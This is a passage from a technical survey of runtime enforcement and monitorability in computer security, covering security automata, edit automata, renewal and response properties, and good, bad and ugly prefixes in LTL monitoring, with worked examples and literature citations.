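The automaton can be in several states at once. After each symbol, it moves to all the states that the transition function allows from any of its current states. If there are no such states, it rejects the input. This is the only way it can reject, as with the closed machines that Alpern and Schneider built in 1987. Ligatti and colleagues use a simpler version, the truncation automaton, which is in one state at a time and responds to each action with either a next state or "halt".

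One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. A `FileRead` takes it to "file read", while any other action leaves it where it is. In "file read" it has a transition for every action except `Send`. A program might make these four attempts:

| Attempted action | State before the action | State after the action | Result |
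|---|---|---|---|
| `Send` | no file read | no file read | passes |
| `FileRead` | no file read | file read | passes |
| `Compute` | file read | file read | passes |
| `Send` | file read | none | the monitor halts the program |

The automaton accepts the same action, `Send`, once and rejects it once. Its state records the relevant past, which here is a single fact. Other policies require more, such as access control, for which Schneider uses a state that lists every user's rights to every object and changes as users grant and revoke rights. Halting monitors also enforce Chinese Wall policies, which bar anyone who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's.

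How well the automaton enforces a policy depends on how well it describes the target's steps. A program may have many ways of sending a message, some well hidden, and Schneider warns that the definition of `Send` must cover them all.

The automaton serves as a monitor by running alongside the target and receiving each step the target is about to take. This works only if the target can't tamper with the automaton or bypass it. The automaton must also fit in finite memory, which rules out some safety properties. For example, if a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, the monitor has to store a total that can grow without limit. Schneider did not expect this to matter for real security policies. Finally, the monitor must be able to stop the events it checks, which it can't do if they are the ticks of a clock.

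Running the automaton need not be slow, because the monitor can ignore any step that would leave its state unchanged, and for memory protection the hardware can already pick out the few accesses that matter. Erlingsson and Schneider built prototypes for Intel processors and the Java virtual machine that insert the automaton's checks into a program's compiled code. The altered program halts itself when a check fails.

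### Payment without delivery

Schneider's example from electronic commerce shows that a halting monitor can restrict what a seller does after payment but cannot make the seller provide the service. A customer *C* pays in the step `pay(C)`, and the seller provides the service in the step `serve(C)`. The monitor's automaton allows the seller to do anything until a customer pays. After `pay(C)`, it allows only `serve(C)`.

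This stops the seller from taking the money and moving on to other business, but it doesn't make the seller deliver. After `pay(C)` the seller can stop, and the automaton has nothing to reject. If the seller tries to do something other than deliver, the monitor halts the seller, but the customer has still paid and received nothing, which is the outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

Schneider explains that no security automaton can specify the stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, because it isn't a safety property. The trace `pay(C)` violates the policy, but extending it to `pay(C) serve(C)` removes the violation. The same is true of availability, if it means that no user is denied a resource forever, because a user could still get access next, however long they have waited.

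### Combining policies, and the policy that forbids everything

If two halting monitors watch the same target and either can stop it, together they enforce both policies. A complicated policy can therefore be a collection of simple automata that rejects an execution whenever any one of them does. Different parts of a system can also run different automata. For example, each machine in a distributed system can enforce the rules for its own events, which reduces communication.

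Halting only shortens a trace, and a shortened trace can't violate a safety property that the longer one satisfied. So when one monitor halts the target, it never causes a violation of another monitor's policy.

Halting a service can violate a liveness property that the full trace would have satisfied. Suppose the service attempts `req bad ack`, which satisfies R2. A monitor for R1 (`bad` never happens) halts the service before `bad`, so the output is only `req`. This correctly enforces R1 but violates R2, because the client never gets an answer.

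For the same reason, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy than necessary still prevents every violation of the original one, but it also stops valid runs. An extreme example is a policy that forbids every action. The empty trace, in which the target does nothing, satisfies this policy, so a monitor can enforce it by halting the target before its first action. That monitor also prevents every violation of R1 and of "no `Send` after `FileRead`", and it is sound for nearly every safety property, though transparent for very few.

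The exception is the only safety property that the empty trace violates. If the empty trace violates a safety property, it must be a bad prefix, since it has no prefix but itself. Every trace continues the empty trace, so every trace violates the property. No monitor can enforce this property, because any output, including none, violates it. Ligatti and colleagues show that this is the only computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce. They conclude that, when transparency requires identical output, halting monitors can enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, the empty trace satisfies it, and a program can decide whether any given finite trace satisfies it.

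### Safety properties that no program can check

Schneider had left the last of those conditions implicit, but it matters because some safety properties are undecidable. *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring* (Kim, Kannan and colleagues, 2002) constructs one from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

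In their example, a trace begins with a string *x* that encodes a program, then the symbol `a`, then a string *y*, the program's input. The symbol `b` may follow, repeated forever, only if *x* halts on *y*. This is a safety property because if *x* runs forever on *y*, the first `b` completes a bad prefix. But to recognise that prefix, a monitor would have to establish that *x* never halts, and no general method can do that.

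If the rule is reversed, `b` may follow only if *x* never halts on *y*. A monitor that only watches can run *x* on *y* in the background and will eventually report a violation if *x* halts, though possibly long after the first `b`. Kim and colleagues require only that a program can eventually recognise every bad prefix, so their definition of what a monitor can check includes the reversed rule. An enforcing monitor has to decide whether to allow the first `b` before releasing it, which would require solving the halting problem. Ligatti and colleagues' condition therefore excludes the reversed rule.

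Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), examine this difference between detecting a violation and preventing it. They give the monitor more information than Schneider did, including the text of the target program. They also add a fourth condition to Schneider's three, that a program must be able to decide whether any given finite execution passes the test. They credit this condition to Viswanathan's *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems*.

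When the monitor has the program's text, the fourth condition rules out some liveness policies. One example is the policy that a program must eventually halt. A test could look beyond the steps taken so far and check whether the program halts on every input. A program that fails this test would fail at its first step, and the failure would be permanent, so the policy meets all three of Schneider's conditions. It doesn't meet the fourth, because no program can carry out the test. Schneider's monitor lacks information about the future, while this one has the program's full text but still can't determine in general what the program will do.

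Viswanathan had shown that the four conditions together describe a known class, the co-recursively enumerable (coRE) policies. A policy is coRE if some checking procedure, given a program's text, eventually rejects every program that violates the policy. The procedure may run forever on a program that complies.

This class contains policies that no analysis can settle before a program runs. One such policy is that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will do so amounts to solving the halting problem. A monitor avoids this problem by waiting until the program is about to write there. By contrast, an analyst can check in advance whether a program stops within 100 steps by simulating it for that long on every possible input of 100 symbols.

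### Violations found too late

Hamlen and colleagues found some coRE policies that no real monitor can enforce, so the four conditions give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. One reason is that the monitor's own intervention may violate the policy. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce "no program may terminate". It also can't enforce "every program must perform a certain action before it terminates", because it may have to terminate a program that has not yet performed the action.

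Whether the first of these rules, "never terminate", is a safety or a liveness property depends on the model. Hamlen and colleagues treat termination as an event in the trace, so the rule forbids an event and is a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues treat a terminated run as a finite trace, so the rule is a liveness property, because any finite trace can be extended forever. A halting monitor fails to enforce the rule in either model.

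The other reason is timing. Imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can neither take it back nor halt the borrower. A program announces that it has finished by performing `release`, and the service then lends the resource to someone else. The rule is that no program may use the resource after releasing it. There are two ways to test for violations:

- At `release`, check whether any possible continuation of the program uses the resource again. This catches the problem in time, but it is undecidable.
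- Wait until the program performs `use` after `release`. This is easy to check, but by then another program may have the resource.

Both tests accept exactly the same programs, so the policy counts as enforceable under the four conditions. A monitor that relies on the late test reports the conflict without preventing it. The proof that monitors can handle every coRE policy allows this delay. The monitor in the proof runs the checking procedure for as many steps as the program has taken so far, and lets the program continue unless the procedure has already rejected it. The procedure eventually rejects every violating program, but possibly after the program has done the damage.

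To correct the class, Hamlen and colleagues turn to program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs. Applied to whole programs, soundness requires that the rewritten program always satisfy the policy, and transparency requires that it be equivalent to the original if the original already did. These requirements also cover the monitor's own actions, because a monitor built into a program is part of what the rewritten program does. Hamlen and colleagues propose that the policies a monitor can really enforce are those that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting.

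Rewriting can also enforce policies outside that class. Suppose an administrator wants to hide the existence of a file, so a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and might wait indefinitely for one run to catch up with the other. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file's name. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't have to identify the programs that would have broken the rule, or halt any of them.

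## 2002–2012: monitors that hold back and insert actions enforce some liveness

A monitor can also enforce more properties without rewriting the target if it can do more than halt it. In the early 2000s, many practical tools could already run arbitrary code when a program attempted something forbidden, but the theory still covered little beyond monitors that halt. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce some non-safety properties if it can suppress the target's actions and insert actions of its own. They report that security researchers had commonly believed monitors could enforce only safety properties, however they responded to violations.

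### The first result, without delays

In 2002, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker defined three new kinds of monitor in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. An insertion automaton can add actions to the target's output, a suppression automaton can drop single actions without halting the target, and an edit automaton can do both. The three researchers first showed that all these monitors still enforce only safety properties if the target may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must release each action of a valid run before it reads the next.

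R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`) shows why. Like a halting monitor, each of these monitors has to let `req` through. If the service then stops, the monitor receives no further action to respond to. Adding an `ack` in advance doesn't help, because it would change the valid run `req idle ack`.

The monitor can do more if we can assume something about the target. Suppose a programmer alters the service so that it always performs an action, `stop`, before it exits, and a timer sends the same signal if the service takes no action for too long. The monitor can then output `req` and wait. If `stop` arrives while the request is still unanswered, the monitor inserts an `ack` first. Bauer and colleagues propose this technique for "bounded availability", the rule that a program must release a resource by some fixed point after acquiring it. If the program hasn't released the resource by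 then, the monitor releases it.

Here the monitor does bring about the good thing, if it can. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, two parties must exchange signed documents. If one has signed and the other refuses, the monitor can't supply the missing signature without the second party's private key.

Suppression can also help a target finish properly. Suppose programs acquire a resource, use it at most twice and then release it, and the operator later cuts the limit to one use. A halting monitor would stop a program at its second use, before it released the resource, while a suppression automaton would drop the second use and let the release through.

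### Suppress and insert

The 2005 paper dropped the requirement that monitors release actions immediately. A monitor could delay actions as long as its complete output on a valid run matched the complete input.

An edit automaton in this version has a finite or countably infinite set of states *Q*, an initial state and a transition function

δ : *Q* × *A* → *Q* × (*A* ∪ {·})

where *A* is the set of actions and · stands for no action. The function takes the current state and the action that the target wants to perform next. It returns a new state and one of two moves:

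- Insert: output an action, and leave the target's own action waiting.
- Suppress: remove the target's action from the input, and output nothing.

An edit automaton can do whatever a halting monitor can. It lets an action pass by inserting a copy of it and then suppressing the original, and it halts the target by suppressing every action from then on.

The monitor can also suppress an action and insert it later. In the meantime, it must behave towards the target as if it had carried out the action, which Ligatti and colleagues call feigning. Some databases handle transactions this way, recording changes in a separate file and applying them only once the transaction is complete.

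### Renewal properties

The properties that a monitor can enforce by holding actions back are the renewal properties. *P* is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace *t*,

*t* satisfies *P* ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of *t* satisfy *P*

For a renewal property, however far one reads along a valid infinite trace, some longer prefix of the trace is also valid. The definition places no condition on finite traces, so if every run of a system ends, every property is a renewal property.

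To enforce a renewal property, the monitor holds every action until the whole input so far is valid, and then releases everything it holds. This is both sound and transparent:

- A valid infinite trace has infinitely many valid prefixes, so the monitor holds each action only until the next valid prefix is complete. The whole trace comes out unchanged.
- An invalid infinite trace has a last valid prefix. The monitor releases that prefix and holds everything after it forever, so the output is valid.
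- For a finite trace, the output is the longest valid prefix, which is the whole trace if the trace is valid.

The method also requires that a program can decide whether a given finite trace is valid. The empty trace must be valid too, because the monitor may never release anything.

Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a valid trace are valid, and an invalid trace has no valid prefixes after its first invalid prefix. The monitor for R1 (`bad` never happens) therefore releases each action immediately until the first `bad`, and outputs nothing from then on.

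R2 is also a renewal property. A finite trace satisfies it if no request is outstanding at the end. If an infinite trace satisfies R2 and contains infinitely many `ack`s, every prefix that ends in `ack` is valid. If it contains only finitely many, the requests must also stop, and every prefix from some point on is valid. In an infinite trace that violates R2, some `req` has no later `ack`, so every prefix containing that `req` is invalid. Since R2 is also a liveness property, an edit automaton can enforce at least one liveness property.

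### Two runs of the service

Suppose the service attempts `idle req idle ack idle`. The monitor for R2 responds as follows:

| Attempted action | Input so far valid? | Monitor's response | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idle` | yes | releases `idle` | `idle` |
| `req` | no | holds `req` | `idle` |
| `idle` | no | holds `idle` | `idle` |
| `ack` | yes | releases `req idle ack` | `idle req idle ack` |
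| `idle` | yes | releases `idle` | `idle req idle ack idle` |

The output matches the input, although the request came out two steps late. Now suppose the service never answers:

| Attempted action | Input so far valid? | Monitor's response | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idle` | yes | releases `idle` | `idle` |
| `req` | no | holds `req` | `idle` |
| `idle` | no | holds `idle` | `idle` |
| every later `idle` | no | holds `idle` | `idle` |

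The complete output is a single `idle`. It contains no request, so it satisfies R2, and the monitor is sound. But the monitor made the output valid by hiding the client's request, which still went unanswered. The edit automaton does leave runs with an answer intact, whereas a halting monitor has to stop the service before its first request.

Transparency prevents the monitor from inserting an `ack` before the service attempts one. After `req`, the service might produce `req ack` or `req idle ack`, both of which are valid. The monitor's output so far must be the beginning of both, so it can output at most `req`. It can't output `req` alone either, because the service might stop there. The same reasoning applies after a thousand `idle` steps, since the real `ack` could still be next. So this monitor inserts only copies of actions that the service has already attempted.

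### Which properties are inside and which are outside

Ligatti and colleagues give several useful renewal properties that are not safety properties. One requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all actions until the audit, then releases them and lets later actions through. If the audit never happens, the monitor outputs the empty trace. The property must exempt programs that do nothing, because otherwise that trace would be invalid.

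In another example, a user may collect credentials any number of times and then log in, and may repeat this indefinitely. A user without credentials logs in as a guest, and nobody may log in as "root", the administrator. This is not a safety property, because collecting credentials without logging in is invalid but a later log-in repairs it. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing repairs a log-in as root. If the system has no root log-in, the rule becomes a liveness property and is still a renewal property.

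More generally, any rule that a run must consist of complete, valid transactions is a renewal property. The monitor releases each transaction once it is complete.

Some other familiar requirements are not renewal properties, and the table below gives a counterexample trace for each. In the last row, `o1` opens resource 1, `c1` closes it, and `o2` and `c2` do the same for resource 2.

| Requirement | Trace | Trace valid? | Valid prefixes |
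|---|---|---|---|
| The program never terminates | `idle` forever | yes | none |
| The program terminates | `idle` forever | no | all of them |
| Every opened resource is eventually closed | `o1 o2 c1 o1 c2 o2 c1 o1 …` | yes | only the empty one |

In the third trace, the program always opens one resource before it closes the other. Each opening has a matching close, but after the first step at least one resource is always open. A monitor that waits until both are closed would hold back a valid run forever. This can't happen with only one resource, because `o1 c1` is a complete transaction.

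The example service has the same problem if each client needs a separate answer. R2 is a renewal property only because one `ack` answers all outstanding requests. If `ack1` answered only client 1 and `ack2` only client 2, a busy service might produce `req1 req2 ack1 req1 ack2 req2 …`, in which every client gets an answer but some request is always outstanding. The monitor would never release any of it. Many real services are busy in this way, so the enforceable version of R2 covers fewer services than it appears to.

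A cleverer edit automaton could enforce little beyond renewal properties. The target may stop after any action, so the monitor's output must be valid each time it finishes processing an action. On a valid infinite trace, the output must also reproduce the whole trace in the limit, so it passes through infinitely many valid prefixes, as the definition of a renewal property requires.

This argument has one gap. Suppose a rule allows a program either to do nothing, or to perform `start` and then `beat` forever. The second trace is valid, but its only valid prefix is the empty one, so the rule is not a renewal property. An edit automaton can still enforce it. Once the program attempts `start`, only one valid continuation exists, so the monitor outputs `start`, stops reading the input and inserts `beat` forever. The monitor for R2 cannot do this because it has other valid runs to preserve.

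With this case included, the characterization is exact. An edit automaton can enforce *P*, with output identical to the input on valid runs, if and only if:

- the empty trace satisfies *P*
- a program can decide whether any given finite trace satisfies *P*
- an infinite trace satisfies *P* exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes, or when it is valid and some prefix of it has no other valid continuation, and a program can compute that continuation from the prefix.

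Ligatti and colleagues think the exception adds little in practice. They found no comparably simple description of what edit automata can enforce when transparency requires only that the output have the same meaning as the input.

### A criterion that does not depend on the monitor's moves

In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) looked for the limits on what a monitor can enforce, whatever operations it uses. They assumed only that its memory is finite at every moment, with no fixed upper limit, and required its output on an invalid run to be the longest valid prefix of that run. A property is then enforceable only if every invalid infinite run has a longest valid prefix, and therefore only finitely many valid prefixes.

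To find out which properties pass this test, Falcone and colleagues used a classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. It starts from some set of finite traces and asks how many prefixes of an infinite trace must belong to that set:

- safety: all of them
- guarantee: at least one
- response: infinitely many
- persistence: all but finitely many.

R2 is a response property whose set consists of the finite traces with no outstanding request. Falcone and colleagues prove that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties, which include all safety and guarantee properties. R2 therefore counts as enforceable, even though a monitor that only observes can never reach a final verdict on it.

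One example of an unenforceable property is the persistence property "from some point on, only `a` occurs". The trace `a b a b …` violates it, but every prefix that ends in `a` would be valid if the run stopped there. There is no longest such prefix, so a monitor that released each one would end up releasing the whole invalid trace. To avoid this, the monitor would have to determine at some point that only `a` will follow.

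Response and renewal properties are nearly the same, but the test in the 2011 paper restricts only invalid traces. The rule about closing two resources passes that test because, if a resource stays open forever, only finitely many prefixes leave both closed. As a set of infinite traces, the rule is a response property. But in the valid trace `o1 o2 c1 o1 c2 o2 …` the two resources are never closed at the same time, so a monitor that releases only valid prefixes outputs nothing. Renewal also requires every valid infinite trace to have infinitely many valid prefixes, so it excludes this rule. Renewal is therefore the safer test of whether a monitor is transparent on infinite runs.

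Falcone and colleagues also show how to build a monitor automatically from an automaton that describes the property. After each action, the monitor performs one of four operations, depending on the automaton's state:

| Input so far | Operation |
|---|---|
| valid, and every continuation is valid | switch the monitor off |
| valid, but some continuation is not | release everything held |
| invalid, but some continuation is valid | hold the action |
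| invalid, and so is every continuation | halt the target |

To enforce R1 and R2 together, the monitor holds actions while a request is outstanding, releases everything when none is, and halts the service at `bad`. On `req bad ack`, it holds `req` and then halts at `bad`, so it outputs nothing, which satisfies both requirements.

Chaining two separate monitors is riskier. Suppose a monitor for R2 passes its output to a halting monitor for R1. On `req bad ack`, the first monitor holds `req` and `bad`, then releases all three actions when `ack` arrives. The second lets `req` through and halts at `bad`, which leaves the request unanswered. If the halting monitor runs first instead, the output is empty and both requirements hold. Bauer and colleagues had already warned that chained edit automata don't always enforce both properties, because the second automaton may insert actions that the first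 forbids.

### What the monitor does with invalid runs

Ligatti and colleagues illustrated edit automata with a market where a customer who takes *n* apples must also pay for *n* apples, in either order. A customer who pays first may browse before taking the apples, but one who takes apples first must pay immediately. They gave a hand-drawn edit automaton for this rule. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried to derive that automaton from Ligatti and colleagues' theorem, which they thought would be an exercise, and could not.

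They then built the automaton that the theorem's proof prescribes and compared the outputs of the two:

| Customer's actions | Output of the hand-drawn automaton | Output of the automaton from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(1) take(1)` | `take(1) pay(1)` | `pay(1) take(1)` |
| `take(1) browse pay(2) take(2)` | `warn take(2) pay(2)` | nothing |
| `pay(1) browse pay(2) take(2) browse` | `browse warn` | nothing |

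The first run is valid, and the two outputs differ only in an order that the rule treats as equivalent. In the second run, the customer takes an apple without paying, browses, and then properly buys two more. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning and completes the later purchase. The automaton from the proof outputs nothing, however long the run continues, because the trace will always contain the unpaid apple. It also couldn't issue the warning, because it only replays actions it has read, and `warn` is not one of the customer's actions.

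Even the hand-drawn automaton did not behave quite as Bielova and Massacci expected from the English description. They expected the second run to produce `warn browse pay(2) take(2)`, with the harmless browsing intact. For other runs, such as the third, they found the description too vague to determine the correct output.

Both automata still count as enforcing the rule, because the definition lets the monitor turn an invalid run into any valid one. Bielova and Massacci call the kind that the proof constructs "Ligatti's automata". At each step, such an automaton either outputs everything read so far or suppresses the current action. The theorem is correct, but they object that it shows little about the monitors people actually write, which are useful mainly for how they handle invalid runs.

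Monitors for the example service have the same freedom. Suppose the service performs one `bad` and then answers ten thousand requests correctly. One monitor for R1 and R2 outputs nothing after the `bad`, while another suppresses only the `bad` and releases each later request with its answer. Both are sound and transparent, but only the second keeps the service running.

The journal version of the critique, *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (2011), presents this as reopening a question that had seemed settled. Falcone and colleagues published a rule the same year that a monitor should output the longest valid prefix. This makes its behaviour on invalid runs predictable, but only by prescribing the behaviour that ruined the later apple purchase. Other researchers have since proposed also requiring the output for an invalid run to be related to the input in a specified way, so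 that a monitor can't replace a slightly faulty run with an unrelated valid one.

### The cost of holding actions back

All of these constructions assume that the monitor can hold an action back without anyone noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give e-mail as a counterexample. Suppose a rule depends on what a program does with the reply to a message. The monitor can't hold the message back until it sees how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. Once the message is sent, the monitor can't take it back. The same problem arises with the tool calls of language-model agents.

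For R2, holding the `req` can prevent the `ack` rather than just delay it. This happens if the service must consult another machine before it can answer, and that machine needs to receive the `req`. The monitor then causes an invalid run where the service would otherwise have produced a valid one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the target's sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In an interactive program, later actions depend on the results of earlier ones, so a buffer can block the whole program.

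Other actions are hard to hold back for different reasons. An action may have a different effect if it happens later. A program may need the result of an input operation before it can continue, or it may communicate with a device over a direct connection that the monitor can't intercept.

Two states are enough to describe R2, but an edit automaton needs unbounded memory to enforce it exactly. Suppose the service performs *n* more steps after the first `req`, each of which is either `req` or `idle`. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences. The monitor must hold whichever one occurs until an `ack` arrives and then release it unchanged, so it needs a different state for each. Because *n* can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of states is enough.

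The problem disappears if only the meaning of the output matters. If `idle` steps have no effect and repeated requests before an answer count as one, the monitor only has to remember whether a request is outstanding, and can output `req ack` when the answer comes. More generally, given a policy described by a finite automaton with *n* states, a program can decide in time proportional to *n*² whether some finite-state edit automaton can enforce it.

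A monitor can often avoid the wait if it is given some prior information about how the target behaves. *Predictive runtime enforcement* uses such information to release immediately some events that the monitor would otherwise delay or block permanently. For example, if a model of the service shows that an `ack` follows every `req`, the monitor for R2 can release each `req` as soon as it arrives. The assurance that the `ack` will come then depends on the model.

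## 2006–2026: what a finite observation can settle

An enforcing monitor only has to make its own output valid. An edit automaton can hold requests back to guarantee that its output satisfies R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`), without determining whether the service would ever have answered them. A monitor that only observes can't change the trace, so it has to determine after finitely many steps whether the service's own behaviour satisfies the property.

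Researchers call a property monitorable if a monitor can be of some use for it. They disagree on how much use is enough, and there are still several competing definitions, as Ferguson, Logan and Standefer note in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026).

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A final verdict has to hold whatever the target does next, so it depends on all the ways in which a prefix *u* could continue:

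- *u* is a good prefix of *P* if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies *P*.
- *u* is a bad prefix of *P* if every infinite continuation of *u* violates *P*.
- *u* is an ugly prefix of *P* if neither *u* nor any finite extension of it is good or bad.

*Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses three verdicts: true after a good prefix, false after a bad one, and inconclusive after any other. LTL is linear-time temporal logic, the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until". The terms "good" and "bad" come from earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi; Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced ugly prefixes. (This Bauer is not the one who worked with Ligatti and Walker.)

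After an ugly prefix, the monitor will output "unknown" forever. A prefix that is neither good nor bad isn't always ugly. The prefix `idle idle` doesn't determine whether R1 (`bad` never happens) holds, but a `bad` on the next step would violate it, so it makes sense to keep watching.

A simpler monitor would treat each prefix as a completed finite trace and report whether that trace satisfies the property. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, reject this because the verdict can change as the trace grows. In their example, "*a* until *b*", such a monitor reports a violation after any number of *a*s, then reports satisfaction as soon as *b* arrives. If the monitor instead counts unfinished traces as satisfying the property, it starts with "satisfied" and may have to switch to "violated".

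Verdicts that never flip cost more computation. To decide whether a prefix is bad, one has to decide whether any infinite trace both starts with that prefix and satisfies the formula. Bauer and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Tools therefore do most of the work before the run starts. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, summarise the standard method:

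1. Build a Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which it accepts at least one infinite trace.
3. Turn each automaton into a deterministic finite one that accepts a prefix exactly when the prefix can lead to a marked state.
4. Run the two side by side on the events as they arrive.

If the first automaton rejects the prefix, no continuation satisfies the formula, so the verdict is false. If the second rejects it, no continuation violates the formula, so the verdict is true. As long as both accept, the verdict is unknown.

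### Two readings of one definition

In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to what the monitor has already read. *P* is monitorable after the prefix *u* if some finite extension of *u* settles *P* one way or the other. This leaves open when *P* is monitorable outright, and there are two natural answers:

- *P* is monitorable if it is monitorable after every prefix.
- *P* is monitorable if it is monitorable after at least one prefix.

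The first reading is the usual one. But in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) think the second is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks meant, because Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable when it is not monitorable after any prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define a property as monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, which is the same as the first reading on infinite traces.

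The two readings give different results for the requirement "the first event is `idle`, or R2 holds". The prefix `idle` is good, so the requirement is monitorable on the second reading. If the first event is `req`, the trace is valid only if R2 holds, and no finite observation can settle R2, as the proof below shows. The prefix `req` is therefore ugly, and the requirement is not monitorable on the first reading.

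Ferrando and Cardoso argue that monitors for such requirements are still worth running if they can detect when a verdict is no longer possible and shut down. A tool can find the states where this happens in advance, because no path in the finished monitor leads from them to "true" or "false". Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, where a monitor stuck on "unknown" would waste scarce memory and processing power.

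### Three cases

From here on, "monitorable" has its usual meaning, that no prefix is ugly.

The property "an `ack` eventually happens" is monitorable. Any prefix *u* can be extended to *u* `ack`, which is good because no continuation can remove the `ack`, so no prefix is ugly. This is also a liveness property, so a watching monitor can confirm some liveness properties, though it can never refute them. In Manna and Pnueli's classification, it is a guarantee property, the mirror image of a safety property, which means that every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.

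*R2 is not monitorable.* Amjad and colleagues prove this in two lines. Any prefix can be continued with `ack` forever, which satisfies R2, or with `req` forever, which violates it, so no prefix is good or bad. Every prefix is therefore ugly, because none of its extensions is good or bad either. R2 is not monitorable under either reading of the 2006 definition, and the standard method produces a monitor that outputs "unknown" at every step.

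*R2 with a ban on two unanswered requests is monitorable.* Falcone and colleagues add the rule that no client may send a `req` while another is outstanding. Any prefix *u* can be extended to *u* `req req`, which is bad because it breaks the ban, so *u* is not ugly.

The third result is weaker than it sounds. The monitor can now report a second request that comes too early, but if the service receives one `req` and then idles forever, the monitor still outputs "unknown" forever, as it did without the ban. R1 and R2 together are monitorable for an equally shallow reason, since any prefix followed by `bad` is a bad prefix. Amjad and colleagues use a similar construction that works for any property. They add a new event *c* and count every trace that contains *c* as valid. The resulting property is monitorable because a *c* could always come next and allow the monitor to give a verdict. Monitorability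 guarantees only that a verdict stays possible, not that the monitor will ever reach one or that it can detect the violations an engineer cares about.

### Classes of monitorability

Stronger definitions do promise more. Amjad and colleagues compare them using the topology from the decomposition theorem. The traces in the guarantee kernel of *P* are those that a finite observation confirms, and the traces outside cl(*P*) are those that a finite observation refutes. What remains is the frontier of *P*:

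frontier(*P*) = cl(*P*) − kernel(*P*)

On a trace in the frontier, a monitor never reaches a verdict. The frontier of R1 is R1 itself, because every trace without `bad` leaves the monitor waiting. The frontier of "an `ack` eventually happens" consists of the traces with no `ack`. For R2, it is the set of all traces. The size of the frontier determines the class:

| Class | Condition on the frontier | What a monitor can achieve |
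|---|---|---|
| Strong | it is empty | a final verdict on every trace |
| Usual (no ugly prefixes) | it never contains all continuations of a prefix | a final verdict stays possible after every prefix |
| Weak | it is not the set of all traces | a final verdict after at least one prefix |

Diekert and Leucker had already found the condition for the middle class in 2014. A property is in the strong class exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property, as "the first event is `req`" is. The weak class strictly contains the middle class, which strictly contains the strong class. R1 is in the middle class but not the strong one, and "the first event is `idle`, or R2 holds" is only in the weak class.

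In the middle class, negating a monitorable property, or joining finitely many with "and" or "or", always gives another monitorable property, which helps when building requirements out of smaller ones. All safety and guarantee properties are monitorable, so every finite combination of them is too. An infinite combination may not be monitorable. For example, "at least *n* `ack`s happen" is monitorable for each number *n*, but all these requirements together mean that `ack` happens infinitely often, which is not monitorable. In the weak class, even joining two properties with "and" can give a property outside the class. "The first event is `idle`, or R2 holds" and "the first event is not `idle`, or R2 holds" are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is R2, which is not.

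Aceto and colleagues had built a similar hierarchy in 2019, based on what a monitor must do. If it only has to avoid wrong verdicts, every property counts as monitorable, since a monitor that always outputs "unknown" is never wrong. The next levels in the hierarchy are the two readings of the 2006 definition. If the monitor must detect every violation, only safety properties are monitorable, and if it must detect every satisfaction, only guarantee properties are.

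The two hierarchies differ at the top because Aceto and colleagues allow runs to end. A monitor that classifies every trace correctly must then classify the empty trace. Its verdict is final and covers all continuations, and every trace continues the empty one, so every trace must get the same verdict. Only the property that every trace satisfies and the property that no trace satisfies allow this. "The first event is `req`" is excluded from the top level because the run might end before its first event.

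### "Currently true" and "currently false"

"Unknown" gives an operator no help with R2, as it doesn't even distinguish a service with a request outstanding from one with none. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore proposed splitting it in two. "Currently true" means that the trace would satisfy the property if it ended now, and "currently false" means that it would not. "True" and "false" remain final. For R2, the verdicts would be:

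| Trace so far | Three verdicts | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| `idle` | unknown | currently true |
| `idle req` | unknown | currently false |
| `idle req idle` | unknown | currently false |
| `idle req idle ack` | unknown | currently true |

The extra verdicts add nothing for safety properties, where "unknown" always means "currently true", or for guarantee properties, where it always means "currently false". They matter for properties that are neither. Falcone and colleagues give the example "*p* always holds, or *q* eventually holds". Until *q* holds, this property is currently true if *p* has held at every step and currently false otherwise. The three-valued monitor outputs "unknown" in both cases, although in the second the property can be satisfied only if *q* eventually holds.

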